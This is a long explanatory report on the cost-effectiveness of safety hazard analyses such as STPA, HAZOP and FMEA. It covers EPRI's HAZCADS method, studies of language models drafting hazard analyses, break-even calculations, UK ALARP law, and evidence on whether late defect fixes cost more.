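STPA doesn't rank the unsafe control actions it finds. Analysts can use fault trees to rank failures, but fault trees often leave out flaws in software design. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has combined the two in a method called HAZCADS.

Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, tried an early version on an invented but realistic system that supplies water to a nuclear plant's steam generators. An ordinary fault tree contained 36 combinations of failures that would stop the water supply. Adding the unsafe control actions from STPA raised the number of combinations to 256, of which 100 involved no hardware failure.

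The list became seven times as long, but eight of the system's 18 digital components did not appear in any combination, so Williams and Clark suggest saving work by concentrating on the other ten. This is reasonable for the one hazard they studied, the loss of the water supply, but one of the eight might still contribute to a different hazard, such as sending too much water.

EPRI staff described a later version in a briefing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023). Analysts first use STPA to list the unsafe control actions of a digital system. They then use the plant's existing risk model to calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged if the whole system failed. An increase of up to one in a million per year puts the system in the lowest of four risk categories. Engineers must change the design if the increase is more than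 one in a thousand per year.

The category determines how much protection the system needs. The team calculates the risk in more detail only if it can't provide enough protection for the initial category. The team also limits the loss scenarios to certain topics, which EPRI says "reduces combinatorial growth".

EPRI tested HAZCADS by giving teams the documents for real plant designs without telling them what had later gone wrong. In one design, software shut down the turbine if all three sensors measuring cooling water flow gave readings that were out of range. The flow was about 550 gallons per minute with one pump running, and the limit was 612. Operators regularly switched between two pumps, and both ran briefly during the switch. The first time they did this with the new design, all three readings went out of range, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down. The designers had not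 considered both pumps running together, but the test revealed the problem.

EPRI puts the success rate in these tests at close to 100%. This is strong evidence that HAZCADS can find real design flaws, although the tests used only problems that were already known. EPRI did not compare the hours with those for a full STPA.

The ranking can be no more accurate than the risk model it relies on. Vesna Dimitrijevic, a member of the committee, objected that the categories use fixed limits suited to today's reactors. Many new designs have such a low risk of core damage that an increase of one in a million could be a thousandfold rise, yet it would still fall into the lowest category. EPRI replied that it was studying how the approach should change for advanced reactors.

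Risk models also usually leave out mistakes in which an operator does something harmful for an understandable reason. EPRI described a control room design in which a second person checked an action by pointing at the touch screen and accidentally activated the control. STPA can identify this kind of mistake, but a team that ranked it using only the risk model might give it too little attention.

### Reusing earlier work

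Analysts can also use Thomas's four broad scenarios as a template, filling in the same sentences for each unsafe control action. In his thesis, Thomas also suggests that if a controller's mistaken belief, such as "there is no pedestrian", could explain several unsafe control actions, the team can investigate its causes once and refer to them wherever they apply.

Reusing answers from another system is riskier. Suppose a company copies the braking table from a car to a city bus. The car's table lists braking at full power for a nearby pedestrian as safe in most cases. On a bus, the same braking could throw standing passengers to the floor, and the table has no column for them. Thomas marks his own examples of typical causes as "not a checklist", and a team that uses a template still has to ask how its system differs.

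### Stopping at a time limit

A time limit makes the cost predictable, but what the team misses depends on where it starts. If the braking team begins with "does not brake" and runs out of time, it may never get to "brakes when it should not" and so miss ghost braking. Looking briefly at every control action before studying any in detail would reduce this risk.

Defenders of short analyses reply that timing can matter more than completeness. The flaws in Google's road-closure program, for example, took little effort to fix because nobody had built it yet. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) claims that catching design flaws this way saved months of rework. Google slides published by USENIX (2025) make the same argument with a chart, which they call a "coarse characterization", of when engineers introduce and find defects. By contrast, the STPA at Rolls-Royce came so late that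 the company had to change a finished design.

A long analysis isn't necessarily a complete one either. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. They scored the project on 70 items based on an industry standard for STPA, and gave 57 of them a zero, meaning the team had not addressed them. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have planned the project around it, but the audit also found basic problems. The team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviewing its work.

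Thomas and Young contrast this longer project with the work of a US Air Force team before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. That team received training, worked with a facilitator and applied STPA in about one to two weeks. The comparison shows that good preparation can matter more than a project's length. It doesn't show that a partial analysis is better than a full one, because the longer project was done poorly and wasn't thorough.

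A short, early analysis is most justified when the design is still easy to change and the team can return to the parts it skipped. To return to them, the team needs a record of which losses, control actions and combinations it left out. Without that record, someone who later approves the system may assume that the team looked for a missing hazard and ruled it out.

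## How much work do software tools and language models save?

Software can reduce the work of a hazard analysis without narrowing its scope, because much of that work is copying, numbering, cross-checking and drafting. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. Published tests mostly count what a tool produced, and hardly any measure how long engineers took to check it.

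### Spreadsheets, editors and design models

A spreadsheet can calculate risk priority numbers and sort the rows of an FMEA. It doesn't track which unsafe control actions lead to which hazards, so when the team rewords or deletes a hazard, somebody has to find every row that refers to it. Raeisdanaei and colleagues write that STPA teams commonly work in Word or Excel and often lose the links between safety requirements and the hazards behind them.

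Dedicated STPA editors store these links. One of the best known is XSTAMPP, from the University of Stuttgart. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *XSTAMPP 2.0* describes several additions, including a plug-in that automatically generates context tables for Thomas's extended form of STPA. Such a program could instantly write out all 36 rows for the emergency braking system, but the team would still have to make the 72 judgements about braking and not braking.

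Other editors check the analysis as the team writes it. The editor in *Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) runs checks and draws the diagrams. Its developers tested it by recreating an existing analysis and left comparison with other tools to future work. *STAMP Tools*, a list kept by PSAS, the MIT group that promotes STPA, includes a free editor that generates unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and looks for errors. HAZOP teams have similar software, which Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur say guides companies through the search for hazards and safeguards.

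System-modelling tools keep the hazard analysis in the same model as the design, so if an engineer removes the link between a camera and a detector, the tool can list every entry in the analysis that depends on that link. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* points AI companies to tools of this kind. Some of these tools use RAAML, a standard language for recording risk analyses, which makes it easier to reuse parts of an analysis.

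A program can also write FMEA rows from a design model. Engineers first record how each component can fail and how it reacts to wrong input. The program then makes one component fail at a time and follows the effects through the model. For the braking system, it would start with "detector marks no one", find that the brake module receives no pedestrian detections, and write "no braking" in the effect column. It can fill in 150 rows in seconds, but only after the engineers have written the rules for every component. It can't identify which pedestrians the detector will miss, because that information isn't in the model.

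Existing tools may not work well for large systems, where they are most needed. Axelsson, Johansson and Svenson evaluated five tools for analysing systems of systems, in which several independently run systems work together. All five supported the steps of the method but scaled poorly.

Timed comparisons between these tools and a spreadsheet are hard to find. In the invented HAZOP of the braking system, writing up took 40 of the 180 person-hours, so a tool that halved this work would save only 20 hours, or 11% of the total. The saving could be larger for a team that has to keep its analysis up to date for years.

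### How people use language models

Language models can draft the entries in a hazard analysis, which ordinary editing software mostly leaves to the analyst. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers, and ten concerned STPA. The main technique was writing a good prompt in 38 papers and retrieval in another 15. In retrieval, a program searches a company's documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

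In an early test, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023), an analyst discussed three versions of a simple system with ChatGPT. Later papers summarise the result differently. Siddique reports that 64% of the responses contained useful information, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues say that fewer than half were correct. Both can be true, since a partly wrong answer can still contain a useful idea. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tried to automate as much of a hazard analysis for cars as possible, but still considered expert review crucial. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* applied ChatGPT to an STPA of automatic emergency braking. It found ChatGPT too unreliable to work alone, but suggested that a carefully designed collaboration with people could outperform human experts.

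Researchers have since given the models more information and narrower tasks. In the workflow of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, an engineer writes the losses and hazards and draws the control structure. The program sends these, with the diagram as an image, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It adds a short definition and some examples, and prompts the model for 50 unsafe control actions at once. The engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds others, and the program then prompts the model for loss scenarios.

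In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use fixed slots to ensure that a language model considers every control action, which a request for 50 items doesn't guarantee. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. An ordinary program then creates four slots for each control action, one for each way it could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot with either an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Each unsafe control action then gets a slot for a safety requirement.

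Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing links and references to unverified standards. If they find an error, the tool won't produce a PDF or send the report by email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. The engineer can always read the draft.

The tool can also give several models the same system to analyze and compare their answers. It matches entries by shared words, so it misses many paraphrases. For most types of entry, comparing meanings instead raised the share of matches by 43 to 61 percentage points. An engineer who investigated every apparent disagreement would therefore spend much of the time on entries that express the same idea in different words.

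The slots guarantee coverage only of the control structure the model proposed. If the model leaves the driver out of the braking system, the program creates no slots for steering. A filled slot can also be misleading. When one model's answers broke off partway through, the tool entered "not applicable" in eight slots and logged the fault. A reviewer who saw only the label could mistake the unanswered questions for harmless cases.

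The choice of model greatly affected the workload. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each action would need a little over two hours per system for GPT-4o's list and about nine hours for Claude Sonnet 4's. No safety engineers scored the results, so it is unclear whether the longer list contained more real hazards or just divided the same hazards more finely.

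### How many proposals are useful?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested their workflow on aircraft brakes, an example from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the prompt also contained hazards that the handbook gives as examples for other systems, such as a satellite that can't collect scientific data. Twenty-two of the 50 scenarios concerned these hazards, and the raters accepted them all. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. Counting these 22 as failures lowers the success rate from 98% to 54%. The raters may have judged each scenario against the full list of hazards they had,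 but an engineer working on the brakes would have had to delete these 22.

The same researchers also used the model to identify which hazards lead to which losses. Its answers matched the handbook's on about 66 of 75 pairs. All the differences were links that the model added, and the researchers think some of them are real links missing from the handbook. A person can check a suggested link quickly, so suggesting links may be a better use of the model than writing scenarios.

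Automated HAZOP has produced a lower share of useful entries. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of pipes and instruments. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures for people to follow. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, which is trivial compared with the time needed to find the valid scenarios.

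Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested what language models could add to expert analyses of software that automatically outlines organs on a scan and plans a patient's radiation treatment. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the software, which listed 68 and 290 failure modes. A team of medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers then asked four language models for more. Each member chose a model and wrote their own prompts, and some supplied the user manual.

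The models proposed 190 failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed. Only three of these had a risk priority number above 125, the threshold for high risk. All three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked one, staff skip a manual check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it.

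One of the earlier FMEAs had already included a missed quality check. Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because it results from confusion about who does the check, whereas the earlier one resulted from too much trust in the automatic plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found the high-scoring risks plausible but said that their own procedures already guarded against several of them. The models made about 63 proposals for every high-risk failure mode, but finding three new high-risk failure modes is still a good result for a system that experts had already analysed twice.

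### Can models pick out the important items?

Reviewers could save a lot of time by reading only the proposals that the model ranks as most serious, but they could miss others that experts would consider serious. Nair and colleagues had both the models and the experts score the 79 failure modes, and the experts didn't look at the models' scores during their discussion. The average risk priority number was 110 from the models and 36 from the experts. Their rankings also differed, with an agreement of 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means the same ranking.

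Newer models have also had trouble with ratings. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the hazard analysis that the standard ISO 26262 requires for cars. Engineers rate how often a situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and how well people could still avoid it. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or into "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

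The researchers collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and used 1,000 of them for the test. All the cases were about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Each model also received three similar cases with the experts' answers. The models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring up to 1.00 out of 1, but much worse at describing how the accident would happen in the given situation, where the best score was 0.20. They tended to leave out details such as a slippery road or the distance to the next car.

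Some of that gap may come from the reference answers. In one published example, the experts describe a downhill road, but the printed scenario summary mentions only an urban road. The model wrote "straight", which isn't in the summary either.

The best model scored only 0.261 out of 1 for the safety level, on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. The highest plain accuracy was 53%, whereas two engineers who independently reviewed the dataset agreed on about 90% of entries before a senior colleague settled the rest. A few fixed rules, such as choosing the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, did better on severity than 12 of the 18 model-prompt combinations.

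Asking the nine models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of level A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer who skipped the cases rated QM would therefore have missed many that needed protection. Developers have released stronger models since this test, but a team still has to read the whole list until it has tried one on its own old analyses.

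### Generation takes minutes and review takes hours

Liang and Sin (2026) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that their workflow produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. They want engineers to spend the time saved on critical review, but they don't report how long that review takes. At three minutes a row, one engineer would need ten hours to review the rows, 30 times as long as the workflow took to generate them.

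Suppose a team generates 400 items and an expert spends three minutes on each. The review takes 20 hours. Whether this saves time depends on how many items the expert keeps and how long it would take to write them by hand. If writing one takes ten minutes, the expert has to keep at least 30% of the proposals to break even:

*break-even share = minutes to review one proposal ÷ minutes to write one item by hand*

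The table below applies this to the shares from the tests above. The times are invented, and the tests counted different kinds of items.

| Share of the 400 proposals kept | Items kept | Hours to write them by hand | Hours saved after a 20-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19%, lowest for HAZOP in Lee and colleagues | 76 | 12.7 | −7.3 |
| 30%, break-even | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 37%, highest for HAZOP in Lee and colleagues | 148 | 24.7 | 4.7 |
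| 42%, FMEA in Nair and colleagues | 168 | 28 | 8 |
| 78%, unsafe control actions in Raeisdanaei and colleagues | 312 | 52 | 32 |

The expert also has to look for hazards that the model missed. If this takes another ten hours, the break-even share rises to 45%, and at the FMEA rate the team loses two hours instead of saving eight. Preparing the prompts and documents adds more time, although the team can spread that over several projects.

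Three minutes may be too short to check a proposal. For example, to check the claim that another program could delay the pedestrian detector, an engineer has to find out which programs share the detector's processor. If checking a proposal takes ten minutes, as long as writing one, the review takes 67 hours and saves no time, even if every proposal is correct.

The table also assumes that the team would otherwise have written every item it keeps. If the team would have stopped after 100 items, writing them by hand would have taken about 17 hours. The 20-hour review then takes about three hours longer, even if the expert keeps 312 items. The team does get a longer list, and some of the new items may be valuable. The radiation oncology study is closer to this case, because the models' proposals supplemented two finished analyses.

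A company could save far more by having one expert review the drafts alone instead of holding a HAZOP with six people. Most of that saving would come from leaving out the other five, who may be the only ones who know how the brakes behave in the cold or how annotators labelled the training images.

The vendors' figures of 60 to 80 percent are for certification as a whole, but they are still hard to reconcile with the braking HAZOP. A 60 percent cut would remove 108 of its 180 person-hours. Meetings and writing took 112 hours, so the company would have to eliminate nearly all of both and add almost no time for checking drafts. In their own tests, Gangopadhyay and colleagues plan to record how long experts take to accept, reject, edit, merge or split each proposal, a figure that most studies lack.

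### Can a draft make the experts worse?

Siddique argues that a plausible draft can reduce the quality of an analysis even when everything in it is correct. Experts who start from a draft tend to think in its categories. They spend most of their time checking what it lists, which leaves less time to find what it omits, and they may doubt an idea of their own because the model didn't produce it. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may shorten the schedule. In the braking example, a team with 60 well-written entries about cameras and radar might spend all its time correcting them and never ask what happens when the driver is already steering away.

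He puts the argument into a formula. If the model finds a share *a* of the hazards, an expert working alone finds a share *h*, and a reviewer with a draft keeps a fraction *r* of that ability, then:

*share found = a + (1 − a) × r × h*

Siddique assumes that the model finds 65% of the hazards and the expert 85%. He sets *r* at about 10%, the product of four assumptions: the draft's categories leave 80% of the possible hazards in view, 30% of the effort goes into independent search, reviewers keep 70% of the findings that the draft lacks, and the schedule shrinks to 60%. Together they find 68%, which is fewer than the expert would have found alone. By this formula, the model would have to find about 84% by itself before a reviewed draft matched the expert. (Siddique gives 74%, but his formula then yields a total of only 76%.)

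Siddique says these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. If the model finds 65%, the draft helps when reviewers keep more than about two-thirds of their ability to find what is missing, and harms the analysis when they keep less. Assuming that 30% of the effort finds only 30% as much is probably too pessimistic, because people often find the easiest problems first. But even without that loss or the shorter schedule, the other two assumptions would leave *r* at 56%, which is still too low for the draft to help.

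The best evidence for his concern comes from outside the field. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The HAZOP worksheets of Lee and colleagues resembled the experts' version but contained mostly invalid scenarios, which shows that a draft can look much better than it is. Neither study tested whether safety engineers overlook more hazards when they have a draft.

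Raeisdanaei and colleagues, however, argue that a model can counter engineers' bias towards what they already believe. The 79 additional failure modes in radiation oncology, which the experts had missed twice, support this. Those experts had finished their own analyses before they saw any proposals, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when the model goes first.

Siddique himself recommends changing the order of work, and he compares four arrangements:

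| Arrangement | Share of hazards found, on his assumptions |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and one expert reviews | 68% |
| The expert analyses and the model only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three experts and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| The expert analyses first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

By the same formula, adding the model to the three experts in the third arrangement raises the share found only from 87.8% to 87.9%.

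The fourth arrangement looks best, assuming the expert has the full time for the first analysis. Siddique says that time pressure can affect this stage too, but leaves it out of the calculation. If a manager cut the expert's time to 60%, as in the first arrangement, and the share found fell in proportion, the total would fall to about 67%. On these assumptions, letting the expert go first improves the analysis only if the company doesn't use the model as a reason to cut the expert's time.

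Drawing the control structure also forces engineers to learn how the system works. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have people draw it, while Tetteh and colleagues have the model draw it and an engineer correct the result. Having the model draw it saves more work at the start, but an engineer who has only corrected a diagram may find it harder to notice a missing controller. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which engineers analyse systems under each arrangement while researchers record how they spend their time and what they find without help.

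## How can one tell whether a hazard analysis is worth its cost?

Tools and narrower scopes can lower the price of a hazard analysis, but a company still has to decide whether the result justifies the price. An analysis pays if it costs less than the harm and rework it prevents:

*fall in the chance of a loss × size of the loss + rework avoided > cost of the analysis and of the changes it leads to*

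A company can record the costs on the right, but it rarely knows how much an analysis has lowered the chance of an accident. It is easier to calculate how much the analysis would have to lower that chance to justify its cost, and then ask whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an STPA of the emergency braking system takes 300 person-hours, as the STPA of the manufacturing process did, and each hour costs the company $150, for a total of $45,000. If the accident would cost $5 million, the analysis breaks even when it lowers the chance of that accident by 0.9 percentage points ($45,000 ÷ $5 million), for example from 3% to 2.1%. This calculation leaves out any savings from avoided rework and the cost of the design changes. If the changes cost another $55,000, the analysis and changes together have to lower the chance by 2 percentage points.

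The starting risk matters as much as the cost. If the chance of the accident is 3%, the analysis has to prevent about three in ten such accidents to repay its $45,000 cost. If the chance is 1%, it has to prevent nine in ten, and below 0.9% even a perfect analysis could not repay its cost by preventing this one accident.

The size of the loss can change the answer even more:

| Loss if the accident happens | Fall in its chance needed to repay $45,000 |
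|---|---|
| $500,000 | 9 percentage points |
| $5 million | 0.9 percentage points |
| $50 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| $500 million | 0.009 percentage points |

When the team is unsure of the loss, it should use the average over the possible outcomes rather than the most likely one. If nine accidents in ten would cost $1 million and the tenth $41 million, the average is $5 million and the break-even point is still 0.9 points. A manager who planned for the typical $1 million accident would require 4.5 points and might reject a worthwhile analysis. But using the average works only if the analysis prevents severe accidents as effectively as mild ones.

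The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the carmaker would pay only $1 million of the $5 million, and the injured pedestrian, the family and the health service would bear the rest, the analysis would have to lower the chance by 4.5 points for the carmaker to break even. An analysis that lowers it by 2 points would save the company $20,000 and everyone together $100,000, so the company would lose money on it even though society would gain.

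Software developers often pay only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. In a 2002 report, the US standards agency NIST estimated that inadequate testing of engineering design software cost the country's car and aerospace sectors $1.84 billion. Developers bore $373 million of this, about a fifth, and users bore the rest. Those users were business customers, so they could complain or buy from someone else, unlike a pedestrian at risk from a car.

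No single company could check afterwards whether the chance really fell from 3% to 2.1%. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 4,800 similar projects with the analysis and 4,800 without it. (This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.)

Schenker and Hugues (2023), who advocate early design analysis for military systems, discuss a similar difficulty in *You Can't Wait for ROI to Justify Model-Based Design and Analysis*. They conclude that return on investment is an inadequate way to justify such analysis, and that adopting it "may require a leap of faith". The break-even figure at least shows how much faith is needed. A company would need very little to spend $45,000 on analysis if a $500 million loss could plausibly happen, but it would need good evidence before spending that much to avoid a $500,000 loss.

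### When may a company refuse a precaution?

British safety law can require a precaution even when its cost exceeds its expected benefit. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, takes the definition of that phrase from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The definition, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

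UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view for pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. A company may decline a measure if:

*costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor*

A break-even test uses a factor of 1. HSE's rules of thumb from the nuclear industry are factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The table applies these factors to the $45,000 analysis, assuming the whole $5 million is harm to people.

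| Test | Smallest benefit that justifies $45,000 | Fall in the chance of the $5 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even | $45,000 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Low risk to the public, factor 2 | $22,500 | 0.45 percentage points |
| Risk to workers, factor 3 | $15,000 | 0.3 percentage points |
| High risk to the public, factor 10 | $4,500 | 0.09 percentage points |

The principle also addresses the carmaker's incentive to ignore other people's losses, because HSE guidance counts risks to people outside the site. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* allows the company to subtract its own savings from the cost. If the analysis saved $15,000 of rework, the net sacrifice would be $30,000, and at a factor of 10 the required fall would shrink to 0.06 points.

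These factors are starting points, and HSE says it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross. It expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. It also doesn't let a company use a cost-benefit calculation as its only argument or to undermine established good practice. So a company couldn't skip hazard analysis that is already good practice in its industry just because a calculation found the cost too high for the benefit.

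The principle's legal foundation is open to some doubt. SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a civil claim for personal injury and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act. Applying the principle to an analysis also takes some interpretation. A guard rail reduces risk directly, but an analysis reduces it only by leading to a change, and nobody knows beforehand what that change will be. A company can judge the cost of a particular fix much more confidently than the cost of looking for one.

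### Do late fixes cost far more?

A hazard analysis could be worth doing for the rework it avoids, even if no accident was ever likely. Klein and colleagues at Google make this argument about the road-closure program, comparing the 26 hours their team spent on the analysis with the months of later work it avoided. The months are an estimate because nobody built the flawed version.

For the general pattern, their slides use Thomas's teaching material and data from *ROI Analysis of the System Architecture Virtual Integration Initiative* (Hansson, Helton and Feiler, 2018). This report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University examines SAVI, an aerospace programme in which engineers check a virtual model of an aircraft's software before building it. For a system with 27 million lines of code, the report calculates a saving of $2.391 billion out of $9.176 billion, or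 26.1%.

That saving was estimated with a model, on the assumption that engineers avoid rework by finding errors earlier. The programme's developers also had a reason to want a favourable figure, because they expected from the outset to need one "to close the business case", according to *Estimating Return on Investment for SAVI (a Model-Based Virtual Integration Process)* (2011).

The underlying claims appear in an earlier SEI paper, *Four Pillars for Improving the Quality of Safety-Critical Software-Reliant Systems* (Feiler, Goodenough and colleagues, 2013). It states that 70% of errors arise in requirements and architectural design, that engineers find 80% of errors only at system integration or later, and that a late correction can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much as an early one. It cites four works for the 70% figure, including NIST's 2002 report.

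A table that NIST's report calls an example has 70% of errors arising in those early stages, and its entries for integration and later add up to exactly 80%. A chart in the same report, marked "Example Only", has 65% of errors found at integration or later. NIST used such examples to explain its method before asking developers for their own figures. Its example cost factors stop at 30, so they can't be the basis for 300 to 1,000, and Feiler and colleagues cite no source for that range. The other three works may support the 70% better.

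SEI staff don't agree on the multiple either. Feiler repeated the higher range on SEI Podcasts (2018), saying that spending $10,000 to fix a problem early could save $3 million to $10 million. Schenker and Hugues put the multiple at up to 80.

The strongest evidence against a steep general rise in the time needed to resolve defects found later also comes partly from the SEI, which employed two of the four researchers. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers logged their working time and defects. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The median time per requirements defect was 13 minutes in requirements review, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. For design defects, the median rose only from 11 minutes in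 design review to 14 in acceptance testing.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The exception was errors made in planning, where the median fix time tripled from 8 minutes to 24. Medians could hide a few defects that took very long to fix, but times for the slowest tenth of fixes did not rise steeply either.

Menzies and colleagues also searched for the origin of the belief and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm used data from large systems of the 1970s. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports the writer Laurent Bossavit's claim that Boehm misrepresented some studies and that one of them found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

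Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Victor Basili write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but closer to five times for small, noncritical systems. They add that good architecture can greatly reduce that factor even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to one small module.

The 171 projects don't settle the question for safety-critical systems. Most were small, with a median team of six or seven people, and the data stop before delivery, so they include no recalls or repairs in the field. All the teams used a development process that emphasises early reviews. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM also told a workshop about steep rises on large projects, with ratios of 137 and 117, although Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the data.

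A few architectural mistakes may account for most of the expensive defects. *The ROI of Systems Engineering* describes projects in which 20% of the defects caused 80% of the rework costs, mainly because engineers had neglected architecture and risk. STPA looks for flaws of this kind, so the average cost of all defects, including spelling mistakes in comments, could understate its value.

Whether the braking analysis can save at least the 300 hours it takes through reduced rework alone depends on how many times longer a late fix is assumed to take than an early one. Suppose the analysis reveals ten flaws that engineers would otherwise have found late, and each takes two hours to fix in the design, for a total of 20 hours.

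| Cost of a late fix, relative to an early one | Where the multiple comes from | Hours of rework avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | Requirements defects in system testing, Menzies and colleagues | 17 |
| 5 | Small, noncritical systems, Boehm and Basili | 80 |
| 30 | NIST's example for errors found after release | 580 |
| 100 | Often after delivery, Boehm and Basili | 1,980 |
| 300 | Lower end of the range in Feiler and colleagues | 5,980 |

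The analysis breaks even on rework at a multiple of 16. That is probably too much to expect for a small program that the company can easily update, but it is quite plausible for a car, where a late flaw might mean new hardware or another round of data collection. A team could replace the published multiples with its own records of what late design changes have cost.

### Hazard counts and prevented accidents

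The number of hazards an analysis found is a poor measure of its value, though companies often report it, partly because it is easy to count. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A review that found only the other 99.7% of the defects would have prevented only about a tenth of the downtime.

Many hazard findings can be worth less together than a single one. Forty findings that each lower the chance of a $10,000 loss by one percentage point are worth $4,000 in total, while one finding that lowers the chance of a $5 million loss by the same amount is worth $50,000. A finding is worth nothing if nobody acts on it, however serious the hazard.

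Claims about prevented accidents come closer to measuring value, but they usually overstate it. Suppose an STPA finds a flaw that could cause the $5 million accident. To value the finding, the team needs three more estimates: the chance that testing and other reviews would have missed the flaw (say 40%), the chance that it would then have caused the accident (5%), and the chance that the fix works (80%). Multiplying them gives a 1.6% chance that the finding prevents the accident, so it is worth $80,000. Someone who says that the analysis "prevented" the accident has in effect set all three estimates to 100% and valued the finding at $5 million.

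Google's claim to have prevented major incidents is hard to verify, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the engineers had left the flaws in Google Maps alone. The flaws were real and cheap to fix, so the analysis may well have been worth its cost. The evidence for the size of the benefit is much weaker.

The evidence is weaker still when analysts study a known accident and report that their method would have prevented it. Like Balgos with the blood analyser, they know where to look and which of many possible warnings mattered. The original team would have had to pick that warning from the whole list, believe it and pay for a change. In blind trials like EPRI's, the analysts don't know what went wrong, so they don't know where to look, but these trials still don't show what a company would have done with the findings.

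### What else could the money buy?

An analysis can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice if another safety measure would prevent more harm for the same money. For machine learning, useful alternatives to compare include outside audits and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Companies seldom publish the costs of these measures in a comparable form, so the best available figures come from ordinary software development.

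The median project in the study by Menzies and colleagues took 271 person-days, or about 2,170 hours at eight hours a day. The table compares several kinds of spending on a project of that size.

| Spending | Share of project effort | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| STPA like Google's partial one, including fixes | 1.2% | 26 |
| Logging time, tasks and defects | Under 3% | Under 65 |
| Weekly team meetings | Up to 2.5% | Up to 54 |
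| Planning and replanning sessions | About 5% | About 108 |
| STPA of 300 person-hours | 14% | 300 |
| Developing high-dependability software instead of low-dependability software | About 50% extra | About 1,085 |

The last row uses a figure that Boehm and Basili estimated from data on 161 projects. The extra money covers much more than analysis, and they calculate that lower maintenance costs roughly cancel it out over a product's life. A 300-hour STPA would use more than a quarter of that extra effort, not counting repeats after each retraining. For a small team this is a serious expense. On the $9 billion aircraft system, $45,000 would be negligible, although an STPA of an aircraft would take far more than 300 hours.

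Inspection, in which colleagues read a document or program looking for errors, is a cheaper way to find defects. Modern Analyst's *The Return on Investment from Better Requirements* reports that one company spent an average of $200 to discover a defect this way, and $4,200 to deal with each defect a customer reported. At $150 an hour, Google's seven road-closure flaws cost about $560 each to find and fix, whereas the $200 covers only discovery. A design flaw that closes the wrong streets may also matter more than a typical defect.

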